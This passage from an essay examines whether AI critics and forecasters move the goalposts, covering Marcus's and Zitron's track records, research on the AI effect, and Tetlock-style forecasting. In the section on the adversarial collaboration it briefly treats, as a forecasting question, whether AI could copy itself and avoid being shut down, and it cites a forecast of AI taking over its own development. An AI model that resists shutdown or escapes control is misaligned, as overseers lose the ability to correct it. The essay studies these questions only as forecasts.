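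No person checked the scores. Claude used its own judgement and recorded no reasons or sources for its verdicts. ChatGPT compared the claims with AI companies' documentation, and a reader asked why OpenAI would ever confirm a criticism of itself on its blog. Other readers found "supported" claims that hardly anyone would dispute, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." The dataset gives that remark the same weight as a claim about the future of deep learning. Marcus's accuracy improved over the years, but one reader suspected that he had limited his checkable criticisms to points nearly everyone agreed on. davegoldblatt conceded that without sources the dataset was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict".

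Scoring measures whether Marcus's claims were true, not what he did when one turned out false, so even perfect scoring would not show how often he moved the goalposts. One reader made the promising suggestion of scoring chains of claims, so that a true statement about hallucination would earn Marcus less credit if he used it to support a false one about progress.

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu scored Zitron, a publicist with a popular podcast and newsletter, because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. Luu declares his own leanings and says that in 2022 he also judged futurists such as Ray Kurzweil generally wrong, in both their predictions and their reasoning. But much of what Luu scored concerns companies' finances, which are weak evidence of what AI can do.

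*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two of the statements about AI ability that Luu mentions. In December 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI's products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Both statements describe the past, so they required no forecasting skill. He made the first in the month of o3's breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1, and the second after the year of the Olympiad golds. Zitron might answer that he meant usefulness, not test scores, but he would need to say how he measures usefulness. Luu did not try to collect all such statements, so we can't calculate an error rate from these two examples. Luu also notes that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

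Enthusiasts' predictions, by contrast, are collected in lists that leave out the successful ones. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has only two categories, falsified and open. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 failures, one per person. That would be a terrible record if 40 people had made dated forecasts, but a very good one if 3,000 had. Some of the Archive's entries are also unfair. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that people could probably automate any mental task that takes under a second, "either now or in the near future". He gave no date, but the Archive lists the claim as falsified in 2021.

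The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a better method. He publishes dated predictions and scores all of them every 1 January. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* adds five that run until 2036. He scores his own predictions, but readers would notice if he left out the misses. If both camps did this, we could calculate how often goalposts move.

### "That's not thinking"

The usual explanation for moved goalposts is the AI effect, in which people dismiss an ability once a machine has it. Gonçalves finds the psychology behind it in a 1948 report by Turing. Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that anyone who has worked out a machine's rules feels little temptation to call it intelligent.

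Pamela McCorduck wrote in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it was not thinking. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published the same year, credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had actually said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If a critic adopts this joke as a definition, "machines are not intelligent" becomes true whatever machines do.

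These observations come from people who worked in or around AI and were tired of the criticism. Two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested a related idea in experiments. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they listed 20 human traits. People share ten of these with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten are distinctive to people, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20 traits, but only slightly on the shared ones.

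About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Santoro and Monin ran further experiments, with 5,111 participants across five studies, to check whether participants were just guessing what the researchers wanted or would react the same way to anything non-human that seemed human. They also found that merely mentioning AI's progress produced the shift.

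Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the shared traits, but participants who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as before. Their finding, which they named the AI effect, therefore differs from the AI effect McCorduck and Tesler described, in which people stop valuing an ability because a machine has it. Santoro and Monin also did not ask what counts as intelligence. They note that they tested people in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs familiar. Neither their summary nor Simmons's article gives the size of the shift, so the finding is evidence only of its direction.

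A later study, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), partly points the other way. It found that people considered attributes of mind less unique to humans after exposure to LLMs. Both results can be right, because someone may decide that humour is not unique to humans and still think it essential to being human.

The closest evidence of a shifting standard comes from research on art. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people judge art made by AI to be less creative, especially if they already believe that only humans can be creative. That belief seems to influence the judgement that ought to test it. But none of these experiments followed people who had named a condition and then seen a machine meet it, so they cannot show how often critics move goalposts.

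### Telling a correction from an excuse

A critic who changes the test after a machine passes may have found a real flaw. Accusing a critic of moving the goalposts is also fair only if the original test was theirs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Marcus objected when Scott Alexander described him as thinking that GPT's performance "proves" something about the approach behind it. Rejecting a standard that Alexander attributed to him does not count as Marcus moving the goalposts.

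Moving a goalpost is easier to justify if the objection was on record before a machine passed the test. Hofstadter's 2011 warning about the Winograd schemas was on record, as was mathematicians' demand, made of the four-colour theorem, that proofs be understood, but Barnett's complaints about the MATH benchmark were not. Still, some honest objections arrive late, because people discover what they meant by a word only when a machine comes close to it. *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a graduate seminar on whether chatbots can be friends. A student had close friends whom they knew only through text, so it seemed that a chatbot could be the same sort of friend. The student then realized that they had always assumed, without stating it, that these friends would meet if one travelled near the other, and that they would be hurt if a friend came to town and didn't get in touch.

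The student's criterion also applies to people, which is the best sign that it was not invented to exclude machines. In his work on performance and competence, Chaz Firestone similarly advises putting people under the machine's constraints before concluding that the two differ. For example, image-recognition software confidently labels some images as objects when people see only something like television static. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a choice of labels for such images and asked which one the machine had picked, people did much better than chance. Part of the apparent difference had come from the task, since the software had to choose a label and people normally don't.

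Cameron Buckner's complaint about inflated ideas of human ability calls for the same check. In an informal version quoted on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus* page, Alexander put the questions Marcus had asked GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. The test involved only one child and a short list of questions, but anyone who says GPT-3's score shows it had no model of the world has to explain why the child's score doesn't show the same about her.

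Suspicions that a model passed a test through leaked answers or shortcuts need evidence too. Caplan checked his suspicion by asking people who knew the field and then giving GPT-4 a new exam. A critic who raises the same suspicion every time a model passes and never tries to check it is using it as an excuse.

The clearest sign of whether critics have moved the goalposts is whether they acknowledge what the machine achieved. A critic can replace a flawed test and still admit that the machine did what the old one required, as Chollet did after o3. That isn't moving the goalposts, even if the critic objected to the test late. Critics who had all their objections on record can still move the goalposts if they refuse to say what passing the test showed.

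Finally, the replacement should be able to produce an unexpected result. *Summits and Goalposts* points out that people once took everyday factual knowledge as a sign of understanding, until LLMs mastered a benchmark of it called CommonSenseQA. A critic can fairly say afterwards that understanding needs something more, provided they say what, build a test for it and predict which systems will fail. Petruzella, writing about claims that AI systems have inner states, distrusts any practice that seems designed to give the same answer whatever the evidence, even when the answer is right. The same standard suits arguments about ability, so a critic who treats one bad transcript as proof that a model cannot reason should also accept a good transcript as some evidence that it can.

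### Did Claude Code and Lean prove Marcus right?

One current dispute suits these tests because both sides have a long written record. Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks, which learn from examples, need to be combined with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules as a calculator does. This combination is called neurosymbolic AI. According to the forum post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, in January 2020 he took GPT-2's failures on easy problems as a clear sign that it was time to consider other approaches.

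In 2026, Gary Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since the LLM, according to PulseAugur's summary of his post. He argued that it goes beyond a pure LLM by using symbolic techniques, and cited the file print.ts from its leaked code. By this reasoning, LLMs that write and run code count as evidence for his position, and so does the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which Lean checked Claude's steps.

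Connectionists, who think that neural networks can account for intelligence, can reply that they expected this all along. In 1986 David Rumelhart and three colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, discussed long multiplication in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Few people can multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper by writing down symbols, looking at them and doing one easy step at a time. The network in the head only has to recognize patterns and learn what to write next. An LLM that writes a line of Lean, reads the error message and tries again works in much the same way.

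Both views were on record long before the results. The 1986 account arguably fits the results better than Marcus's early work does. His 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, argued that the mind itself manipulates symbols, whereas Lean is an external tool for the network, as paper is for a person. The results fit his later, looser call for hybrid systems quite well.

A mathematician who checks a proof in Lean still gets credit for reasoning, so Claude's use of Lean cannot show that Claude doesn't reason. Marcus can accept this, because his main claim is about how engineers should build AI. Some of his critics agree with him about the engineering. A commenter on frontpage who used to be a fan of his argues that coding agents are exactly the neurosymbolic systems he wanted, with the LLM providing flexibility and ordinary software providing the checks. The commenter complains that this has hardly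 affected the rest of what Marcus says about LLMs.

Researchers can test how much the symbolic parts contribute by removing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat one of the best symbolic planners without using tools. GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3's games without the hand-built software that one team had used to make earlier models write each game's rules as a program. These results count against the strong claim that LLMs cannot reason well without symbolic tools.

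But Marcus can fairly reply that a reasoning model tested without tools may still have gained much of its skill from the symbolic checkers that scored its answers in training. Lean was also clearly necessary for the Riemann proof, because nobody would have trusted such a long proof without a computer check.

His concessions are incomplete. He has called both Claude Code and the Riemann proof major advances. But if hybrids now work, it is partly because deep learning, which he said was hitting a wall, has made the LLMs inside them far better. A reader of the claims dataset wished that he "would just admit he was wrong" about that.

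The main weakness in the case for Marcus's vindication is that it predicts so little. If every LLM that can run code is neurosymbolic, nearly every useful system from now on will be, and none could count against him. The connectionist reply has the same fault, since a network that learns to use any tool confirms it. But the two sides do seem to disagree about future systems. Marcus should expect hand-built symbolic parts to matter at least as much as they do now, while connectionists should expect better models to need fewer of them because the models will write their own. Someone could test this by giving several generations of models the same tasks with and without the hand-built parts. The ARC-AGI-3 results favour the connectionists so far, but they come from one benchmark and cover less than a year.

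Marcus did not move a goalpost here, since he had asked for hybrids before anyone built these. He can fairly say that neural networks do better with exact tools, but their success with tools does not show that they were incapable of reasoning.

### The main cases side by side

The cases below are the best documented, so a percentage calculated from them would not show how often goalposts moved overall. Some of the people involved had named a condition for changing their minds, while others had only made a claim or forecast that events could contradict.

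| Who | Condition, claim or forecast | Was it met? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be chess champion by 1967 | 30 years late | Simon admitted his mistake in 1996 |
| McCarthy, 1968 | A program will beat Levy by August 1978 | No | Paid, and regretted that progress had come from brute force |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | No chess-only program will beat everyone | Refuted in 1997 | Gave up the idea that chess needs general intelligence |
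| Winograd schema designers, about 2010 | A near-perfect score will indicate common sense | Nearly, in 2019 | Conceded the test but not the common sense |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists in five years, or ten at most | Not in five; disputed after ten | Said he had meant only image analysis |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A simple sum is beyond any pure language model | Refuted by GPT-3 in 2020 | Bender kept the wider claim |
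| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that a pushed table carries what is on it | Refuted | Still wants a different approach |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | AI will reach no more than one of seven milestones by 2026 | Refuted | Both conceded early |
| Caplan, 2023 | No AI will get A's on five of six exams by 2029 | Open, but GPT-4 got two A's | Changed his mind in public and kept the bet open |
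| Chollet, June 2024 | 80% on ARC within a year, without special training, would quite possibly point towards AGI | Partly, in December 2024 | Conceded that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but not that it was AGI |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024 | LLMs cannot plan; no refuting score named | o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems | Reported the jump, put o1 in a new category and asked about cost and guarantees |
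| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Mostly not | Made a new forecast for the end of 2027 |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | AI will do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | Marcus puts the number so far at about zero |
| Litt, 2025 | AI will not write top number theory papers on its own by March 2030 | Not yet, strictly | Conceded in August 2026 |
| Authors of AI 2027, 2025 | AI will take over its own development during 2027 | Behind schedule but still open | Published their scores and revised the dates |

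Strictly, moving the goalposts means replacing a stated condition after a machine has met it, without conceding anything. None of these cases clearly qualifies, mainly because so few critics had stated a condition. More often, a critic's example failed but the broad claim survived, as with LeCun's example of the table and Bender and Koller's example of the sum.

The planning group's case is the hardest to judge. After o1 did well at planning, the group shifted its focus to cost and to whether the model could guarantee a correct plan. No human planner can meet that second standard either, but the group had openly acknowledged o1's improvement.

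Enthusiasts more often moved the date. AI 2027 showed the arithmetic behind each change, so readers can see how far the forecast slipped and judge whether the new date is any better. Musk gave a new deadline without explaining why the old one had failed.

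## What do people now say would change their minds?

In 2025, some of the people who disagree most about how fast AI will change the world began asking each other what would change their minds. Several of the conditions they gave are still open. Most of these name a task, but fewer include a date, and very few specify who will judge whether they have been met.

### Narayanan answers Cotra

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan thinks there is a speed limit, because AI systems often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organizations. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who made ten predictions for 2026, suspects that companies could get round the limit by training AI on games, code and simulations until it picks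 up new jobs quickly. When they debated this in April 2025, she asked what would shift his view. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss four results that he said would do so:

- Someone develops a real-world skill mostly in a lab, such as driving, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
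- AI companies let their own systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.
- By the end of 2026, there is a general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights without special preparation, and works well enough that people want to use it.

Narayanan was clear that these results would matter. He called the second "super convincing" and said the assistant would significantly change his evaluation. Only the assistant has a deadline, which is this month. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Cowork had brought agents to millions of people, and companies now sell assistants that send emails and make purchases. Whether these assistants work well enough is a matter of opinion, and nobody agreed on who would judge.

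Outsiders cannot check the condition about AI companies unless the companies reveal how they use their systems. Both debaters wanted them to reveal more.

Narayanan said he did not make his conditions more precise because he finds yes-or-no questions, which forecasters like, very narrow. He would rather have each side list the indicators its worldview predicts, collect the data and let people judge which worldview fits better. This is sensible, but unless the weight of each indicator is decided beforehand, each side can later emphasize the ones that support it. Agreeing on a list and a panel in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did for their ten tasks, would reduce the problem.

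Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped start CRUX ("Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations"), a project that tries to collect better evidence by testing AI on long, messy tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In a post of the same title, they ask, for example, whether AI can ship a real product, run a scientific experiment from start to finish or navigate a government bureaucracy. These tasks are much closer to Narayanan's four conditions than a benchmark is.

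### Two camps that could not find a near-term disagreement

In July 2025, Kapoor and an AI 2027 co-author attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. Both groups of authors then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

The clearest condition that Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted is in the essay. Their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within ten years, or by about 2035. Strong AGI means systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The standard is so high that AI could take over a great many jobs without meeting it.

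They also wrote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems automate the work of building better ones. This could happen much sooner, but they set no threshold for it. AI already does part of that work, and people could argue for years about when it does enough to count.

The two groups agreed on several expectations for 2029, including that the world would probably look much as it does now at the start of that year and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The second expectation is already doubtful, because an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős in May 2026. It holds only if mathematics does not count as science or the model was not independent enough. Neither group had said which views it would give up if AI made such discoveries early.

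They also agreed that even at the end of 2029 they would not be very surprised if AI sometimes failed badly at booking a flight to Paris. Narayanan's condition about the assistant is therefore one-sided. A good assistant by the end of 2026 would count strongly against his view, but the lack of one would hardly count against AI 2027.

The two sides have probably come to disagree about the near term since their joint essay. In that essay, the three AI 2027 authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. A year later, their group expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Both forecasts can come true, but an AI research staff better than the best human one in 2027 would be hard to reconcile with a speed limit.

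Some of the remaining dispute is harder to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they see little middle ground between the two views. They say their view describes how AI comes to affect society and does not predict any particular effect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the more testable claim that even very advanced AI would spread slowly because of safety concerns.

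### A search for questions that would move both sides

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most systematic attempt to find such questions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The median initial estimate was 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics.

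Over eight weeks the opponents read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. They looked for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour.

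For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then think about catastrophe. The organizers calculated the rest. Suppose Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, her estimate after a "no" must be

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157

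So she would move from 20% to either 28% or about 16%. The organizers calculated the question's value of information by weighting each move by its probability. A second measure estimated how much closer an answer would bring two opponents. A question can score well on the first measure and badly on the second if both people would move but stay just as far apart.

Alice's question resembles one of the best they found, on whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had such abilities. The answer was expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

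The number is small partly because sceptics thought the event so unlikely. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that METR would find these abilities, but would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it did. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to move much, because if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their estimate should already be higher than 0.1%. They can still expect to change their estimate a lot if the unlikely event happens.

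Most questions about AI's abilities would have barely changed participants' forecasts of catastrophe. The median sceptic would have put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not. Worried participants would have moved slightly in the opposite direction. Both groups already thought AI would probably surpass people in over 95% of economically important areas by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% and 88%), so another impressive result would have given them little new evidence about danger. Their answers imply that AI's mathematical results in 2026 should hardly have changed their minds about the risk.

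The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. One of the best for the worried group was whether respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people want, would change theirs. If those researchers did, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not move. It is reasonable to expect people you trust to have good reasons for changing their minds, but a condition like this doesn't specify what would persuade those people.

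By the end, the medians had moved to 20% and 0.12%, though some participants attributed the change to events outside the project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap.

The project also gives a reason to distrust stated conditions. Worried participants had said that particular government policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of the six who lowered theirs during the project did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Worried participants also estimated the chance of catastrophe after two events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Their median estimate was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but 17% when they had an hour, which is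 lower than where they had started.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reached a similar result without bringing opponents together, by using several LLMs to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had made about AI. Guests on opposite sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On extinction, they disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the state of the technology but not about how fast it would improve or whether people could recover from its failures. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, so asking for the missing premise is often a good first step.

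### Scepticism about speed

The philosopher Dan Williams is a sceptic who accepts most of the recent evidence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, written two days after the Riemann proof, Williams (2026) rejects the idea that LLMs are fancy autocomplete and refuses to predict that deep learning will hit a wall. But he doubts that AI will automate AI research within a few years, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world shortly afterwards. He expects each step to be slower or more uneven than enthusiasts think, though he says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive.

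This position is easier to refute than it looks, because "slower than its proponents expect" can be checked against the proponents' own dates. One forecast he cites is a century of technological progress in a decade. He would be wrong if that happened, and he will have reason to change his mind much sooner if AI 2027 is right about 2027. A long delay would support him, but he would need to say how long, since a superintelligence that arrived two years late would do little to support his scepticism.

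LeCun's case for world models, which predict the results of actions, is harder to test. Programming agents improved greatly in late 2025 without, as far as Wiblin could tell, any progress on world models. That is evidence against the view that such agents required a new design. But LeCun could reply that writing software is much easier than acting in the physical world, or that the agents had learned a world model without anyone building one in. The second reply is fair only if a world model can be detected by something other than the system's success. Otherwise he could attribute any success to a world model and any failure to the lack of one.

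### What would lengthen short timelines?

People who expect superintelligence soon have been less specific about what would make them expect it later. Cotra mostly asked questions in the debate, but her argument suggests one condition. She imagined that ten million practice runs on video games might let an AI learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. Narayanan's speed limit would gain support if each new job kept needing its own enormous supply of data. Cotra admitted that researchers have no good way to measure this, because they rarely know what a model has already seen.

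The AI 2027 condition is that nobody at the AI companies expects an automated coder by 2029. Like the forecasters' best questions, it depends on other people's opinions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes about AI timelines, stated a more measurable condition in the title of a post that Wiblin lists. He would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made the company's employees four times as productive. Someone with short timelines could likewise agree to lengthen them if productivity stayed below some figure.

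Another possible test is the length of software tasks that AI can do. Wiblin says it has doubled every four months since mid-2024, or grown eightfold a year. A return to the earlier pace of doubling every seven months would be a clear slowdown. But by July 2026 METR had run out of standard tasks hard enough for the best models, so a slowdown would be hard to see.

| Who | Evidence | Threshold | Date | Judge |
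|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan | A general personal assistant | People want to use it | End of 2026 | None |
| Narayanan | A reliable but costly agent | Reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding | None | None |
| Narayanan | AI companies defer to AI | About the level of a team leader | None | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong AGI, developed and deployed | The best people, at virtually everything | About 2035 | None |
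| Sceptics in the collaboration | AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | A finding by evaluators | 2030 | METR or a similar group |
| AI 2027 authors | No AI company staff expect an automated coder by 2029 | Nobody | None | None |
| Greenblatt | Mythos makes Anthropic's staff more productive | Four times | None | None |

### Making one condition testable

Narayanan's condition about the assistant needs the least revision because it already includes a task and a date. Its main problem is the phrase "well enough that you'd want to use it". Whether people actually use the assistant is a good measure of that. Using a tool can also change minds quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Wiblin reports that two months later Karpathy had tried the newest agents and reversed his view.

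A testable version, with invented numbers, might read:

Narayanan will say publicly that he expects AI to affect the real world sooner than he did in April 2025 if, after a three-month trial, at least thirty of fifty participants pay to keep using an AI assistant and let it send emails and book travel without approving every step. A survey firm that he and Cotra both accept will run the trial. The participants will have no ties to AI companies, and each will receive the best general assistant on sale on 31 December 2026. They will connect it to their own email and bank card and use it without special help.

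The trial would take place in 2027 but keep the original deadline by covering only assistants already on sale. Three months gives the novelty time to wear off. The new version sets no limit on mistakes because Narayanan asked only that people want to use the assistant. They might forgive a cheap one for errors that would get a human assistant fired. A test on imitation websites would be easier to run but would change his meaning, because his argument is about the real world.

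The rule about approving every step is the most debatable addition. Narayanan did not mention it when he accepted the condition. But earlier in the debate he had distinguished agents that write reports from agents that take costly actions, and an assistant that must ask before every purchase avoids most of the difficulty of taking such actions. He and Cotra would have to agree on the rule before the trial. They could also agree on what she would concede if fewer than thirty people kept the assistant.

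## How far should this record affect trust in experts?

Few readers can run a trial to settle a dispute like the one between Narayanan and Cotra, so they have to decide whom to trust. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying this problem in the 1980s, after political advisers misjudged the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Reagan was a dangerous idiot, conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and both explained away what happened. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people don't correct their views whatever the result.

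### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports on almost 20 years of forecasts. Begley, in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*, counts 82,361 predictions from 284 people. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and each expert divided ten points among them. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and on discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

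The experts in Tetlock's study barely beat someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. They lost to simple rules that assume recent patterns will continue, and they did no better in their own fields than outside them. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so the study gives no reason to prefer amateurs. The economist Bryan Caplan thought the study was too hard on the experts, because Tetlock had asked only difficult questions and left out absurd answers that any expert would reject.

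The experts' style of thinking made the most difference. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and people who combine many small ideas foxes. Foxes scored better on both measures and learned more from surprises. Tetlock estimated that foxes changed their beliefs 59% as much as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs 19%. If a critic's confidence in her view should fall from 80% to 36% after an AI model passes a clean planning test, it would fall to 54% at the foxes' rate and to 72% at the hedgehogs' rate.

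### What experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock's experts had a small stock of defences, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Defence | AI case |
|---|---|
| "It almost happened" | Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and Anthropic later reported 80% |
| "Only the timing was off" | Musk's deadline for superhuman AI stays one or two years away |
| "My conditions weren't met" | The AI 2027 authors' latest forecast assumes that nobody slows development by much |
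| "I made the right mistake" | Amodei could say that a false alarm about entry-level jobs was better than no warning |
| "I expected it all along" | Aaronson meets people who say nobody ever denied that AI could do what it has just done |

Some of these defences are reasonable. AI 2027, for example, stated its assumption in advance, which is very different from discovering it after a missed prediction. But even an honest condition can let a forecaster avoid admitting a mistake. Dan Gardner and Tetlock point out in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can nearly always say the condition was not met.

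A good check is whether people accept the same defence from their opponents. Many of Tetlock's experts wanted credit for near misses, but almost none gave it to rivals whose predictions nearly came true. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for the defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

### A mistake about AI experts

The best-known review of AI forecasts seemed to show that AI experts predicted no better than non-experts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They also found little support for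 the joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save their own lives.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were therefore in both groups. Sotala (2016) conceded the error in a post with the same title, and credited its discovery to the open data.

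Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, though the numbers are small. AGI researchers expected AGI soonest, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it. The review therefore doesn't show that experts know no more than anyone else, although the experts disagreed too widely for most of them to be right.

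### Three kinds of expertise

An AI expert may know how a system works, where it fails now, or what its successors will do. There is good reason to expect experts to be worst at predicting successors. Armstrong and Sotala summarize research showing that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback. An engineer who changes a training method can learn within weeks whether it helped, and a critic can test a suspected weakness in minutes, but someone who forecasts AGI may wait decades to learn whether the forecast was right.

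Knowing how AI systems work seems to help only a little with forecasting. Hinton and LeCun both helped invent modern neural networks, but Hinton's prediction about radiology was too early, and LeCun was too pessimistic about what a model could learn from text. Experts beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but perhaps only because the experts were more optimistic about technology in general.

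Knowing where a system fails now can help with short-term forecasts, but it helps less with longer-term ones. Chollet understood o3's weaknesses well enough to predict that it would score below 30% on his next test. But Marcus has been much more reliable about specific technical faults than about deep learning hitting a wall, and Litt knew what models lacked in 2025 but not how soon that would stop mattering. How long a fault lasts depends on what engineers try next, and someone testing today's model can't see that.

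Armstrong and Sotala thought people could predict "grind", meaning progress that takes only work and money, much better than insight. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they took the problem's age as a sign that nobody was about to solve it. That was sensible in 2012, but Claude later did much of the work on the proof. If computing power can produce insights, money may make insights more predictable too.

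A few people may have a separate talent for forecasting AI. Williams notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. One success is weak evidence, because Gardner and Tetlock point out that hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea, make more than their share of spectacular correct forecasts along with many false alarms. Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027, predicted events too early but has been right about much of the direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

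### Who gains from which answer?

Company leaders profit when investors expect a lot from AI. Anthropic's seven founders took out nearly $2 billion when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Researchers with rival methods also stand to profit if LLMs alone fall short. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds world models, and Chollet and Knoop founded a laboratory for program synthesis.

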